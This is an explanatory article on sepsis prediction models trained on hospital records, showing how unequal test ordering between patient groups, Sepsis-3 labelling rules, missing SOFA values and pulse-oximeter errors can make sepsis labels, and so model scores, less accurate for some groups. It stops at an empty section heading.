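# Sepsis prediction from hospital records when patient groups are tested at different rates

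## Sepsis, hospital records and how a prediction model is trained

A sepsis prediction model is a computer program that estimates how likely a hospital patient is to have sepsis, or to develop it soon, from the measurements and orders already in the patient's record. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection, and hospitals use the models to warn staff early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the current version of its model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

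A sepsis prediction model learns from the records of past patients, each labeled as having had sepsis or not. The label usually depends on whether a clinician ordered certain tests and treatments, so untested patients tend to be labeled as not having it. If clinicians test one group less often than another at the same level of illness, the records understate sepsis in the less-tested group, and the model can underestimate that group's risk.

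### What sepsis is and why hours matter

The immune system contains most infections where they start, but in sepsis its response becomes extreme and damages the body's own tissues. Blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls, small clots form, and organs such as the kidneys, lungs and brain receive too little oxygen, according to StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference. If blood pressure stays low even after intravenous fluids, doctors call the condition septic shock. Bacteria cause most cases of sepsis, but viruses, fungi and parasites can also cause it. Common signs are fever, a fast pulse, rapid breathing, confusion and pain, all of which have many other causes. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) cites estimates published in 2020 of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, a fifth of all deaths.

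Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and they remove the source of infection where there is one, such as an abscess. Delaying treatment appears to increase mortality. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 4% increase in mortality for each hour's delay. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, give a higher figure of 7.6% an hour, counted from when blood pressure drops. These figures come from comparing patients treated sooner with patients treated later. The two groups can differ in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

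The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the main international treatment guidelines, recommends antibiotics within an hour for anyone with probable or definite sepsis or possible septic shock, though it rates the evidence for that timing as very low certainty. For a patient with possible sepsis but no shock, it suggests a quick investigation, and antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. When infection looks unlikely, it suggests withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient. How fast a patient is treated therefore depends on how likely the clinician thinks sepsis is, which the clinician must judge early and with incomplete information.

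### The tests, and why none of them confirms sepsis

Five laboratory tests come up again and again in the care of these patients and in the data that models learn from.

- A blood culture shows whether germs grow from a sample of the patient's blood. Results usually take one to three days, according to HealthLink BC's *Blood culture*, and germs from the skin can contaminate the sample and give a false positive, as UF Health's *Blood culture* explains.
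- Lactate is a substance that builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. ARUP Consult, a guide to laboratory testing, treats more than 2 millimoles per litre as abnormal.
- A complete blood count gives the numbers of the different blood cells, including white cells, which infection can push up or down, and platelets, which help blood to clot and can drop sharply in sepsis.
- A metabolic panel is a set of chemical measurements. Among them is creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; the comprehensive version also has bilirubin, which rises when the liver does.
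- An arterial blood gas, from blood drawn out of an artery, shows how much oxygen and carbon dioxide the blood carries and how acidic it is. A clip on the finger can stand in for the oxygen reading, but the Campaign's guideline warns that the clip is less accurate in patients who are in shock or have darker skin.

No test settles whether a patient has sepsis. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can measure troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. For sepsis, "we don't have that 'slam-dunk' troponin-type diagnostic marker", the laboratory scientist Alison Woodworth said in a talk reported by CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists. This is because sepsis is defined as organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Tests can provide evidence of infection and organ failure, but they can't measure whether the body's response to the infection is causing the organs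 to fail, so a clinician has to judge that.

Even the parts of a sepsis diagnosis that can be tested are uncertain. StatPearls reports that over one third of clinical sepsis cases have negative blood cultures. Lactate also rises with heart failure, liver disease, diabetic emergencies and some common medicines, according to UCSF Health. Someone with chronic kidney disease may have had high creatinine for years. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign therefore calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single test should rule in or rule out.

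Clinicians routinely order blood counts and metabolic panels for many kinds of complaint, but they generally order a blood culture because they are specifically worried about infection. The Campaign recommends a culture for every adult with possible sepsis, ideally before the first dose of antibiotics. A culture order is therefore evidence that the clinician suspected infection, whatever the result.

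### From records to alerts

Sepsis prediction models are trained on electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records hospitals keep of each patient's measurements, orders, treatments and diagnoses. Epic's current model, for example, uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications, procedures and previous use of health care. Dutta and colleagues describe how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained its own copy of this model on about 250,000 adult visits from the first five months of 2023.

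Each of those visits must be labeled as sepsis or not. Experts can't read the charts from all 250,000 visits, so developers write a rule that a computer can apply. The usual rule is based on Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition. It labels a visit as sepsis if the record shows a culture order and antibiotics close together in time, plus new organ dysfunction.

Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example of such labelling in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*. They began with 148,128 adults who had entered a Boston hospital through its emergency department, and kept the 96,992 who had at least one of four laboratory values that reveal organ trouble. Their rule labelled 10,175 of these patients as septic and 75,172 as not septic. It left 11,645 patients, more than it labelled septic, without a label because they did not meet the Sepsis-3 criteria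 but had a billing code for sepsis or a positive culture.

Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. A common way to measure the fit is the log loss. If the model gives a visit a probability *p* of sepsis, the penalty is −log *p* when the label is "sepsis" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "no sepsis". For a visit labeled "no sepsis", a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.30 and a score of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.22. Over many visits, the average penalty is lowest when *p* equals the share of sepsis labels among visits with nearly the same inputs. If 100 past visits had nearly the same inputs and 20 of them were labeled "sepsis", the best score for the next such visit is 0.20.

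So the model estimates the chance of a sepsis *label*, which equals the chance of sepsis only if the labels are right. This holds for any model trained this way. Epic's model consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, while Chaganti and colleagues used a neural network.

Once in use, the model scores every patient from 0 to 100 at short intervals (every 15 minutes for Epic's model). The software alerts a nurse or doctor when a patient's score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses. Some hospitals respond to a positive screen with a "sepsis huddle", in which a team gathers at the bedside to speed up diagnosis and treatment. This often leads to a lactate test, cultures and antibiotics that nobody had yet ordered.

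The choice of threshold depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that a threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each true case. Acting on every patient with a risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine false alarms per true case, and lowering the threshold to 5% means accepting up to 19.

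### How to measure whether a model works

Suppose a hospital tries a model on 1,000 visits, 50 of which (5%) involve sepsis. Wong and colleagues recorded sepsis rates from 2.2% to 7.1% at four American health systems. The counts below are invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| No alert | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of septic visits that set off an alert (30 of 50, or 60%). Specificity is the share of non-septic visits that do not (830 of 950, or 87%), and the remaining 13% is the false-alarm rate. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (30 of 150, or 20%), so staff respond to five alerts for each septic patient they find. A lower threshold would move visits from the "No alert" row to the "Alert" row, raising both sensitivity and the number of false alarms.

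Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. Sensitivity is calculated only from the septic column and specificity only from the non-septic column, so neither changes if only the ratio of septic to non-septic visits changes, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains. If 20 of the 1,000 visits were septic instead of 50, the model would raise about 136 alerts at the same sensitivity and specificity, and only 12 (9%) would be correct. Two patient groups with different rates of sepsis can therefore have different positive predictive values even if the model distinguishes septic from non-septic visits equally well in both.

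The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen septic visit above a randomly chosen non-septic one. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the model ranks 38,000 of them correctly. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

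The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the scores are the right size. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no patient would then seem to need treatment. It would, however, worsen calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 have the condition. Hospital scores often cannot be read this way. Dutta and colleagues report that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

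Good calibration overall can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital's patients fall into two equally large groups with true sepsis rates of 4% and 6%, and a model predicts an average risk of 5% for each. Its average prediction for the whole hospital is correct, but it overestimates the first group's risk and underestimates the second's.

### Two patients with the same illness

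All these measures depend on the table's column headings being correct. In a real evaluation, the columns come from labels, which are based on what clinicians did.

Suppose two 68-year-old women arrive at the same emergency department. Both have a temperature of 38.4°C, a fast pulse, new confusion and a urinary infection that has begun to damage their kidneys. The first woman's doctor suspects sepsis, orders cultures and a metabolic panel, and starts antibiotics. The second woman's doctor attributes the confusion to dehydration, gives fluids and orders no culture. Although the women are equally ill, the first visit will be labelled "sepsis" and the second "no sepsis".

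The second label reflects a common assumption among developers that an untested patient would have had a normal result, as Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) describe in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. The two visits give a model nearly identical inputs with opposite labels, so the best-fitting score lies somewhere between them. If missed patients like the second woman came evenly from every group, scores would be too low for everyone. If they came mostly from one group, and the inputs let the model tell the groups apart, its scores could be too low for that group in particular. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because other items in a record can correlate with race.

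The question is whether this happens in practice, how large the effect is, and what can reduce it. Clinicians order tests for only some patients, and those orders help determine which patients are labelled as having sepsis. The labels shape the model's scores, and a score above the threshold raises an alert. The alert prompts new orders, which become training data for the next version of the model. A gap in testing between patient groups can grow if a doctor who is unsure whether to order a culture sees a low score and decides against it, but it can shrink if an alert leads a doctor to test a patient who would otherwise have been sent home.

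Some of these links are much easier to check than others. Anyone with access to the records can count orders, labels and alerts, but they can't look up whether the second woman had sepsis, because her doctor did not order the tests that might have shown it.

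## How test orders decide who is recorded as septic

The Sepsis-3 rule treats a culture order and antibiotics close together in time as a sign of suspected infection. It measures new organ dysfunction by a rise in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which is based mostly on laboratory results. A clinician has to order nearly all of these tests and treatments before the record can show sepsis.

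### Suspected infection: two orders close together

The maximum time allowed between the culture and antibiotic orders depends on which came first. In the version that Chaganti and colleagues applied to their Boston patients, antibiotics must follow within 72 hours if the culture came first, and the culture order must follow within 24 hours if the antibiotics came first. By convention, the time of the earlier event counts as the time the clinician suspected infection. Some versions accept only blood cultures, while others accept a culture of any body fluid.

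The rule requires a culture order, whatever the result, so it misses patients who have bacteria in the blood but no culture order. Requiring a positive result would exclude most septic patients. *Performance of bedside tools for predicting infection-related mortality* covered 958 hospital admissions and classed 347 as sepsis, of which only 26 had a positive blood culture.

The order is also an imperfect guide to who is septic. Clinicians took a blood culture in 229 of those 347 septic admissions (66%), so a rule that accepts only blood cultures would miss the other 118. They also took blood cultures in 250 of the 611 admissions without sepsis, so fewer than half of the admissions with a blood culture were septic.

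In a study of an Amsterdam intensive care unit, requiring a culture more than halved the share of emergency admissions counted as septic. Williams, Edinburgh and colleagues (2024), in *Application of the Sepsis-3 criteria to describe sepsis epidemiology*, first counted infection whenever doctors started or stepped up antibiotics, leaving out doses given as routine prevention. Using this definition and a rise in SOFA score, 45.4% of emergency admissions counted as having sepsis, including septic shock. When they also required a culture within 24 hours, the share of the same admissions fell to 20.0%. Some of the patients no longer counted probably had no infection, and others probably had an infection that nobody cultured, but the records don't show which patients were which.

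The rule also labels some patients without sepsis as septic. Suppose a trauma patient's kidneys begin to fail because of blood loss. The doctors can't rule out infection, so they take cultures and start antibiotics, then stop them two days later. The record contains a culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction, which is enough to meet the Sepsis-3 definition. *Defining Posttraumatic Sepsis for Population-Level Research* describes this kind of false label and recommends reviewing the charts of patients with negative cultures. Patients whose doctors investigate thoroughly are most at risk of being mislabeled this way.

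### Organ dysfunction: the SOFA score

The SOFA score rates each of six organ systems from 0 points (normal) to 4 points (severe failure), for a total of up to 24. For each organ system, the table shows the data required by the original 1996 version and a finding that scores 2 points.

| Organ system | A finding worth 2 points | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Ratio of arterial oxygen to inhaled oxygen below 300 | Order for an arterial blood gas |
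| Kidneys | Creatinine of 2.0 to 3.4 mg/dL | Order for a metabolic panel |
| Liver | Bilirubin of 2.0 to 5.9 mg/dL | Order for a comprehensive metabolic panel |
| Clotting | Platelets below 100,000 per microlitre | Order for a complete blood count |
| Circulation | A low dose of certain drugs that support the heart | Order for the drug (low blood pressure alone gives 1 point) |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale of 10 to 12 out of 15 | Bedside examination |

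Four of the six organ systems normally need a blood sample to be scored, although very low urine output also scores points for the kidneys. A patient with no blood drawn can score only through blood pressure, drugs, urine output and the coma scale, a bedside rating of how alert and responsive a patient is. The coma scale may also be missing. Chaganti and colleagues left the brain out of the score because their emergency department data had no coma scale, so a septic patient's confusion adds no points in their labels.

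Sepsis-3 requires the SOFA score to rise by at least 2 points near the time of suspected infection. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) used the standard window, from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it. They also followed the standard practice of scoring each organ by its worst value in the preceding 24 hours. Because only the worst value counts, a patient with four creatinine measurements in a day has more chances to reach a cut-off than a patient with one.

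Measuring a rise in the score also requires a starting value, and emergency patients often have no earlier results on file. The usual solution is to assume a starting score of zero. For someone with chronic kidney disease whose creatinine has been 2.5 for years, the first blood test then looks like a sudden rise of 2 points. One culture and one dose of antibiotics would be enough to record that patient as septic.

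### When a value is missing

If nobody measured a patient's bilirubin, software normally gives the liver 0 points, the same as for a normal result. This applies the untested-as-negative rule to a single organ.

There is a reasonable argument for treating missing values as normal, because doctors tend to skip a test when they expect a normal result. Most of the missing values therefore probably would have been normal. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* tested this indirectly. On the first day in intensive care, the liver value was missing for 27.7% of patients and the clotting value for 14.2%. The score predicted death better when missing values were assumed to be normal than when they were filled in with statistical estimates.

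That result is an average over all patients, so it would not show a difference between groups. If doctors need more suspicion to order tests for one group than for another, more of the first group's missing values would have been abnormal.

Intensive care records can lack much of the data needed for a SOFA score. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) revised the score using records from 3.34 million intensive care patients in nine countries. Of the roughly one million patients for whom they could compute a total score, only 116,481 (12%) had data for all six organs. The median original SOFA score was 3 when missing values were scored as normal, and 8 among patients with complete data. Much of this difference must be real, since doctors order full sets of tests for their sickest patients, and 19.3% of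 the patients with complete data died in intensive care, against 9.5% overall. The figures don't show how much organ failure went unrecorded because of missing values.

The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, replaces local habits with explicit rules for missing data. ACDIS's *Reviewing SOFA-2*, written for staff who check hospital documentation, lists separate rules for data missing on the first day and afterwards. Ranzani and colleagues scored missing values mainly as normal. The 2026 study of daily scores did the same at the start and later carried each patient's last known value forward. Over half of the carried-forward values were zeros. A patient whose doctors don't repeat a test can therefore keep an old normal score while the organ fails.

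The 2016 definition of sepsis remained in use after the SOFA score changed. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis*, published in January 2026, still uses its wording and notes that nobody had yet evaluated SOFA-2 in septic patients. Using SOFA-2 with the 2016 definition would change some patients' sepsis labels. In an American database of 289,000 patients, Ranzani and colleagues found that 40% scored lower on SOFA-2 than on the original, typically by 3 points, and 11% scored higher. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, recommend that researchers calculate both scores for a while so that old and new data remain comparable.

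### When a finger clip replaces a blood sample

The lung score's input is the most awkward to obtain, because an arterial blood gas requires a needle in an artery. *SOFA-2 reclassification* (Kocataş, 2026) cites a large group of intensive care admissions, 30.2% of which had none of the variables needed for the lung component under one version of the score. When there is no arterial sample, SOFA-2 lets staff use the reading from a pulse oximeter, the clip on the finger, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes.

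An approximate reading is better than assuming healthy lungs, but the pulse oximeter clip is less accurate in patients with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) compared clip readings with arterial samples taken at nearly the same time. When the clip read 92% to 96%, which usually reassures staff, the arterial sample showed a dangerously low saturation, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

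A pulse oximeter reading that is too high makes the lungs look healthier. For example, if a patient breathing 40% oxygen has a true saturation of 87%, the ratio of saturation to inspired oxygen should be 87 ÷ 0.40, or about 218. If the oximeter shows 94%, the ratio becomes 235, and the patient scores one point lower if a cut-off lies between the two. A doctor who sees the high reading may also decide against taking an arterial sample, which would have exposed the error. Sjoding and colleagues did not study sepsis labels, so the number of labels this changes is unknown. The error would matter most for patients it leaves one point short of the threshold.

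### The same illness, hour by hour

Of the two 68-year-old women with urinary infections, Anna is the one whose doctor suspected sepsis, and Beth is the one whose doctor suspected dehydration. In this invented example, scored with the original SOFA, both have a creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL (2 points), platelets of 130,000 (1 point) and mild confusion, with a coma score of 14 (1 point). Both still pass a normal amount of urine and were healthy before, so each has a true SOFA rise of 4.

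| Time since arrival | Anna's record | Beth's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Fever, fast pulse, coma score 14. SOFA 1 | Fever, fast pulse, coma score 14. SOFA 1 |
| 0:40 | Doctor orders cultures, blood count and metabolic panel | Doctor orders fluids |
| 1:30 | First antibiotic dose. Suspected infection, dated 0:40 | No new entry |
| 2:00 | Creatinine and platelet results arrive. SOFA 4, label "sepsis" | No results, so kidneys and clotting score 0. SOFA 1 |
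| 10:00 | Antibiotics continue | Urine strip suggests infection. Doctor prescribes antibiotic tablets without a culture |
| 48:00 | Cultures grow nothing. Label remains "sepsis" | Confusion clears and Beth goes home. Label "no sepsis" |

Beth received antibiotics for an infection, and the infection had damaged her kidneys, but her record meets neither half of the rule.

Omitting every blood test for a feverish, confused patient would be unusual, but smaller omissions have the same effect. If Beth's doctor had ordered the blood count and metabolic panel but no culture, her SOFA score would have been 4 and she would still have been labeled "no sepsis". If the doctor had ordered cultures but neither blood test, she would have met the infection requirement but scored only 1 point, and her label would have been the same.

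A late test can also correct the label but leave the timing wrong. Suppose a new doctor orders cultures and blood tests for Beth 20 hours after she arrived, and her creatinine is still 2.3. The culture falls within 24 hours of her first antibiotic tablet, so the rule now labels her septic and dates her suspected infection to 10 hours after arrival, compared with 40 minutes for Anna. A model trained to predict sepsis would treat Beth's first ten hours as time before sepsis, although she was already as ill as Anna.

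Sepsis-3 was not meant to fix an exact hour of onset. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 22 studies of prediction models and found that some had altered the time windows for this reason. Two models can therefore both be described as predicting "Sepsis-3" several hours ahead when those hours are counted from different onset times.

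### Three other ways to label sepsis

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across hospitals. To meet the definition, a patient must have a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, or fewer if the patient dies or leaves hospital sooner. The patient must also show a sign of organ failure, such as needing a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure, a doubling of creatinine or bilirubin, or a steep fall in platelets.

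The four-day requirement excludes many patients like the trauma case, whose doctors stop antibiotics once they find another cause. The doubling requirement avoids counting people with chronic kidney disease as septic because of creatinine that is high but steady. It also makes the label depend on testing in a new way, since a doubling takes two measurements. Anna's single creatinine of 2.3 would not qualify until another result showed that her usual level was half that or less.

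Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, uses the SEP-1 measure to judge hospitals' sepsis care. The measure requires a clinician's note of suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation (abnormal temperature, fast pulse, fast breathing or an abnormal white cell count) and a sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of each other. The note takes the place of a culture order, but several of the organ signs, including high lactate and high creatinine, still need a laboratory order.

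Hospital coders assign billing codes after discharge, based on what doctors wrote. No particular test is necessary, but a doctor must have recognized sepsis and named it. In *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, a German study, reviewers read 10,334 charts and found 1,310 cases of sepsis with organ failure. Doctors had used the word "sepsis" in 88.9% of the cases that received the matching code, but in only 29% of those that did not.

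Coding practice also varies by hospital. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, the share of true severe sepsis cases that received a code ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another. Coded patients tend to be the sickest. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* reports that 29.1% of patients with one group of sepsis codes died within 30 days, compared with 15.5% of patients whom record reviewers identified using Sepsis-3.

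### How often the definitions agree

*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied five definitions to the same 286,759 adult hospital stays in St. Louis. Sepsis-1, the oldest, dates from 1991 and requires only suspected infection and two of four signs of inflammation.

| Definition | Stays labeled septic | Hours from admission to onset | Died in hospital | Also had a sepsis billing code |
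|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 2.9 | 13.6% | 37.4% |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 18.8% | 40.1% |
| Billing codes | 7.2% | – | 20.4% | – |
| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 22.5% | 48.5% |
| CDC Adult Sepsis Event | 4.4% | 4.6 | 24.1% | 54.5% |

Stricter definitions find fewer and sicker patients, but the CDC definition also includes patients whom Sepsis-3 does not. In total, 21,550 stays met the Sepsis-3 definition, 12,494 met the CDC definition, and only 7,763 met both. So 64% of the Sepsis-3 stays were not CDC events, and 38% of the CDC events did not meet Sepsis-3.

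The overlap was larger in the Boston data, where Chaganti and colleagues found that 5,308 of 10,175 Sepsis-3 patients (52%) also met the CDC criteria. The patients who met only Sepsis-3 were more likely to have kidney disease, liver disease, clotting disorders or bleeding. These conditions raise the SOFA score without infection, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from false Sepsis-3 labels. But the CDC criteria can also miss patients with real sepsis, such as those who recover after three days of antibiotics.

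Reported sepsis rates also vary because developers choose which patients to include. Five of the prediction studies that Moor and colleagues reviewed used only MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, yet the share of patients they reported as septic ranged from 7.7% to 63.6%. Some studies had discarded non-septic patients to balance their training data, so differing definitions of sepsis explain only part of that range.

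### How often the rules agree with doctors

Two record-based rules can agree and both be wrong, so it is better to test them against doctors' judgment. Lindner and colleagues did this in a 22-bed surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. Every afternoon for a year, the senior doctor on duty, who was treating the patients, recorded whether each one had sepsis. When two doctors rated the same patient, they almost always agreed on whether sepsis was present.

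The Sepsis-3 rule found 67.2% of the stays that the doctors had labeled septic and correctly left out 93.6% of the others. Its sensitivity fell to about 55% when it also had to detect sepsis no later than the doctors and at most 24 hours before them. For sepsis that began during the intensive care stay, sensitivity was below 40%.

These labels depended mainly on the test orders used to establish infection. Nearly every patient in intensive care has some organ dysfunction, so the SOFA score ruled out few patients. It was 2 or higher on 89.5% of the days that doctors rated as free of sepsis. The infection requirement alone excluded 16.6% of the stays that doctors had called septic.

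Suspicion of infection was also a poor basis for defining sepsis. The doctors who agreed well on sepsis agreed only slightly on whether a patient had a suspected infection. Doctors also ordered blood cultures on 18.3% of the days when they saw neither sepsis nor widespread inflammation.

The Mannheim unit treated many neurosurgical patients and monitored everyone closely, taking nearly four blood cultures per stay on average. Its results can't show how often emergency departments miss sepsis, because patients there may leave after a few hours without a culture. The doctors' opinions also don't prove that a patient had sepsis, because no test can confirm them.

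Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping*, adapted the CDC criteria to allow for other illnesses that affect the organs, and applied them to 233,252 visits at three Maryland hospitals. Physicians reviewed only cases that the method had flagged, and confirmed sepsis in 79% of those they reviewed. Their review therefore measures false positives well, but not how many septic patients the method missed.

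Henry and colleagues compared the other definitions with billing codes instead of physicians' judgments. Only 7% of Sepsis-3 cases had a sepsis code, against 12% for SEP-1, 29% for the CDC event and 32% for their own method. Hospitals fail to code much of their sepsis, so these figures don't show what share of cases were real. In St. Louis, 40.1% of Sepsis-3 cases had a sepsis code. One likely reason for the gap is that the Maryland data included patients whom the emergency department sent home, while the St. Louis data covered only admitted patients.

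Reading the charts of unflagged patients would help only partly, because a later reader did not examine the patient, as Lindner and colleagues note. A reviewer of Beth's chart would find a fever, confusion and a urinary infection, but no creatinine result to show that her kidneys were failing.

### Who ends up in the septic group

Because the definitions select different patients, they can also select different proportions of each social group. *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to 11,791 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III: Sepsis-3, the CDC and Medicare criteria, and three sets of billing codes. Under the same definition, the share of patients labeled septic differed significantly by race, insurance, language and marital status. The overall share also varied by definition.

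Of the patients, 5,783 met the Sepsis-3 criteria for sepsis. Of these, 72.6% were White, 8.7% Black, 3.3% Hispanic and 3.1% Asian. Medicare insured 58.1%, private insurers 28.3% and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, 9.9%. English speakers made up 89.4% and Spanish speakers 2.0%, or 117 people. In groups this small, a few extra culture orders could noticeably change the share labeled septic.

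The St. Louis comparison likewise found that its definitions produced septic groups with significantly different demographics. In the German chart review, women made up 40.8% of the severe cases reviewers found, but only 35.9% of those with the matching billing code. A researcher who used codes to find septic patients would have underestimated women's share of the disease.

These comparisons cannot establish why the shares differ. One group may have more sepsis, receive more tests, or have more of the chronic illnesses that are wrongly counted as new organ failure under Sepsis-3. These causes can also offset one another. Suppose doctors take cultures and give antibiotics to 200 patients in each of two groups of 1,000, and chronic kidney disease affects 10% of the treated patients in one group and 25% in the other. If software sets every patient's starting SOFA score to zero and the kidney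 disease alone adds 2 points, it labels 20 patients septic in one group and 50 in the other, even if no infection has damaged an organ.

If doctors also fail to test 30 septic patients in the group with more kidney disease, the 30 extra false labels and the 30 missing true ones cancel out, and the two groups' recorded sepsis rates look as they would if the records were equally accurate for both. A model trained on these records would still learn from wrong labels, because some patients with long-standing kidney disease would be recorded as septic and some untested septic patients would be recorded as not septic. This problem would be hard to detect in most studies, since only one of the 22 that Moor and colleagues reviewed reported its patients' ethnicity.

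## Who gets tested: measured differences between patient groups

Unequal test ordering can make Sepsis-3 labels less accurate for one group of patients than for another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, distinguish two kinds of inequality. *Disparate censorship* is any difference between groups in P(t), the probability that a patient is tested. *Undertesting* occurs when one group has a lower P(t | r), the probability of a test among patients whose true risk is r, than another group at the same risk.

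Two groups' overall testing rates don't show whether doctors test patients at the same risk equally often. Suppose doctors take cultures from 80% of high-risk patients and 5% of low-risk patients in both groups. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are at high risk, the overall testing rates are 20% and 12.5%, even though doctors test patients at the same risk equally often. Now suppose 30% of the second group are at high risk and doctors take cultures from only 55% of them, but still from 5% of its low-risk patients. Both groups then have a testing rate of 20%, but 45% of the second group's high-risk patients go without a culture, compared with 20% of the first group's.

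Researchers can calculate testing rates directly from hospital records, but they have to estimate true sepsis risk, and most of the uncertainty in the studies below comes from that estimate.

### Emergency visits in Boston and Michigan

The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 study of two American teaching hospitals. Chang and colleagues compared Black and White adults who visited the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019, or at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor between 2015 and 2022. They excluded psychiatric admissions, which involve few laboratory tests, leaving 336,824 visits in Boston (27.4% by Black patients) and 541,310 in Michigan (18.9% by Black patients). Emergency departments suit this comparison because patients there generally don't choose their doctor.

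Before any adjustment, White patients received every test in the study more often than Black patients, except D-dimer, a blood test for clots. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. But the groups also differed in ways that affect how many tests a patient needs. The median White patient was nine years older than the median Black patient at both hospitals. Triage nurses, who score arriving patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), rated White patients as slightly more urgent, with an average score of 2.57 against 2.76 for Black patients in Boston.

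The researchers paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit at the same hospital, matching on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, and excluded visits without a match. Complaints matched if the text staff typed on arrival was the same apart from capital letters and word order. The table shows the results for the matched visits. A positive gap means that White patients had the test more often, and the brackets show the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation.

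| Test | White, Boston | Black, Boston | Gap in Boston, points | Gap in Michigan, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

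Matching removed most of the gap in blood count testing, but the remaining gap was similar and statistically significant at both hospitals. For arterial blood gases, which the lung part of the SOFA score needs, no difference in testing was significant at both hospitals.

Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer cultures than matched White patients, but less than 3% fewer blood counts. The culture gap looks like the smallest in the table because the differences there are absolute and few patients have a culture at all. A Sepsis-3 label also depends more directly on the culture than on any other order.

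A rough calculation shows how many sepsis labels undertesting might remove. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 visits by Black patients involve sepsis, and that the whole Boston gap is undertesting, so 9 patients in every 1,000 go without a culture that a similar White patient would have had. Suppose also that any of the 9 who are septic would have met the rest of the Sepsis-3 rule. If all 9 were septic, the records would miss 18% of the group's sepsis. If 48% were, as among the admissions with a blood culture in the study of bedside tools, the records would miss about 9%. If doctors mostly skip cultures they expect to be useless, and only one in ten of these patients was septic, the records would miss about 2%. The gap in labels therefore depends on which patients go without cultures, as well as on the size of the testing gap.

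Doctors ordered troponin, a heart attack test, more often for Black patients than for White patients with the same complaint. If Black patients had fewer blood tests because of shorter visits or less willingness to have blood drawn, troponin tests should have been less common too. The pattern fits better with doctors suspecting different illnesses in the two groups, or with real differences in health, such as more heart disease among Black patients. The study had no information on why doctors ordered each test.

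### Testing rates in the data that models learn from

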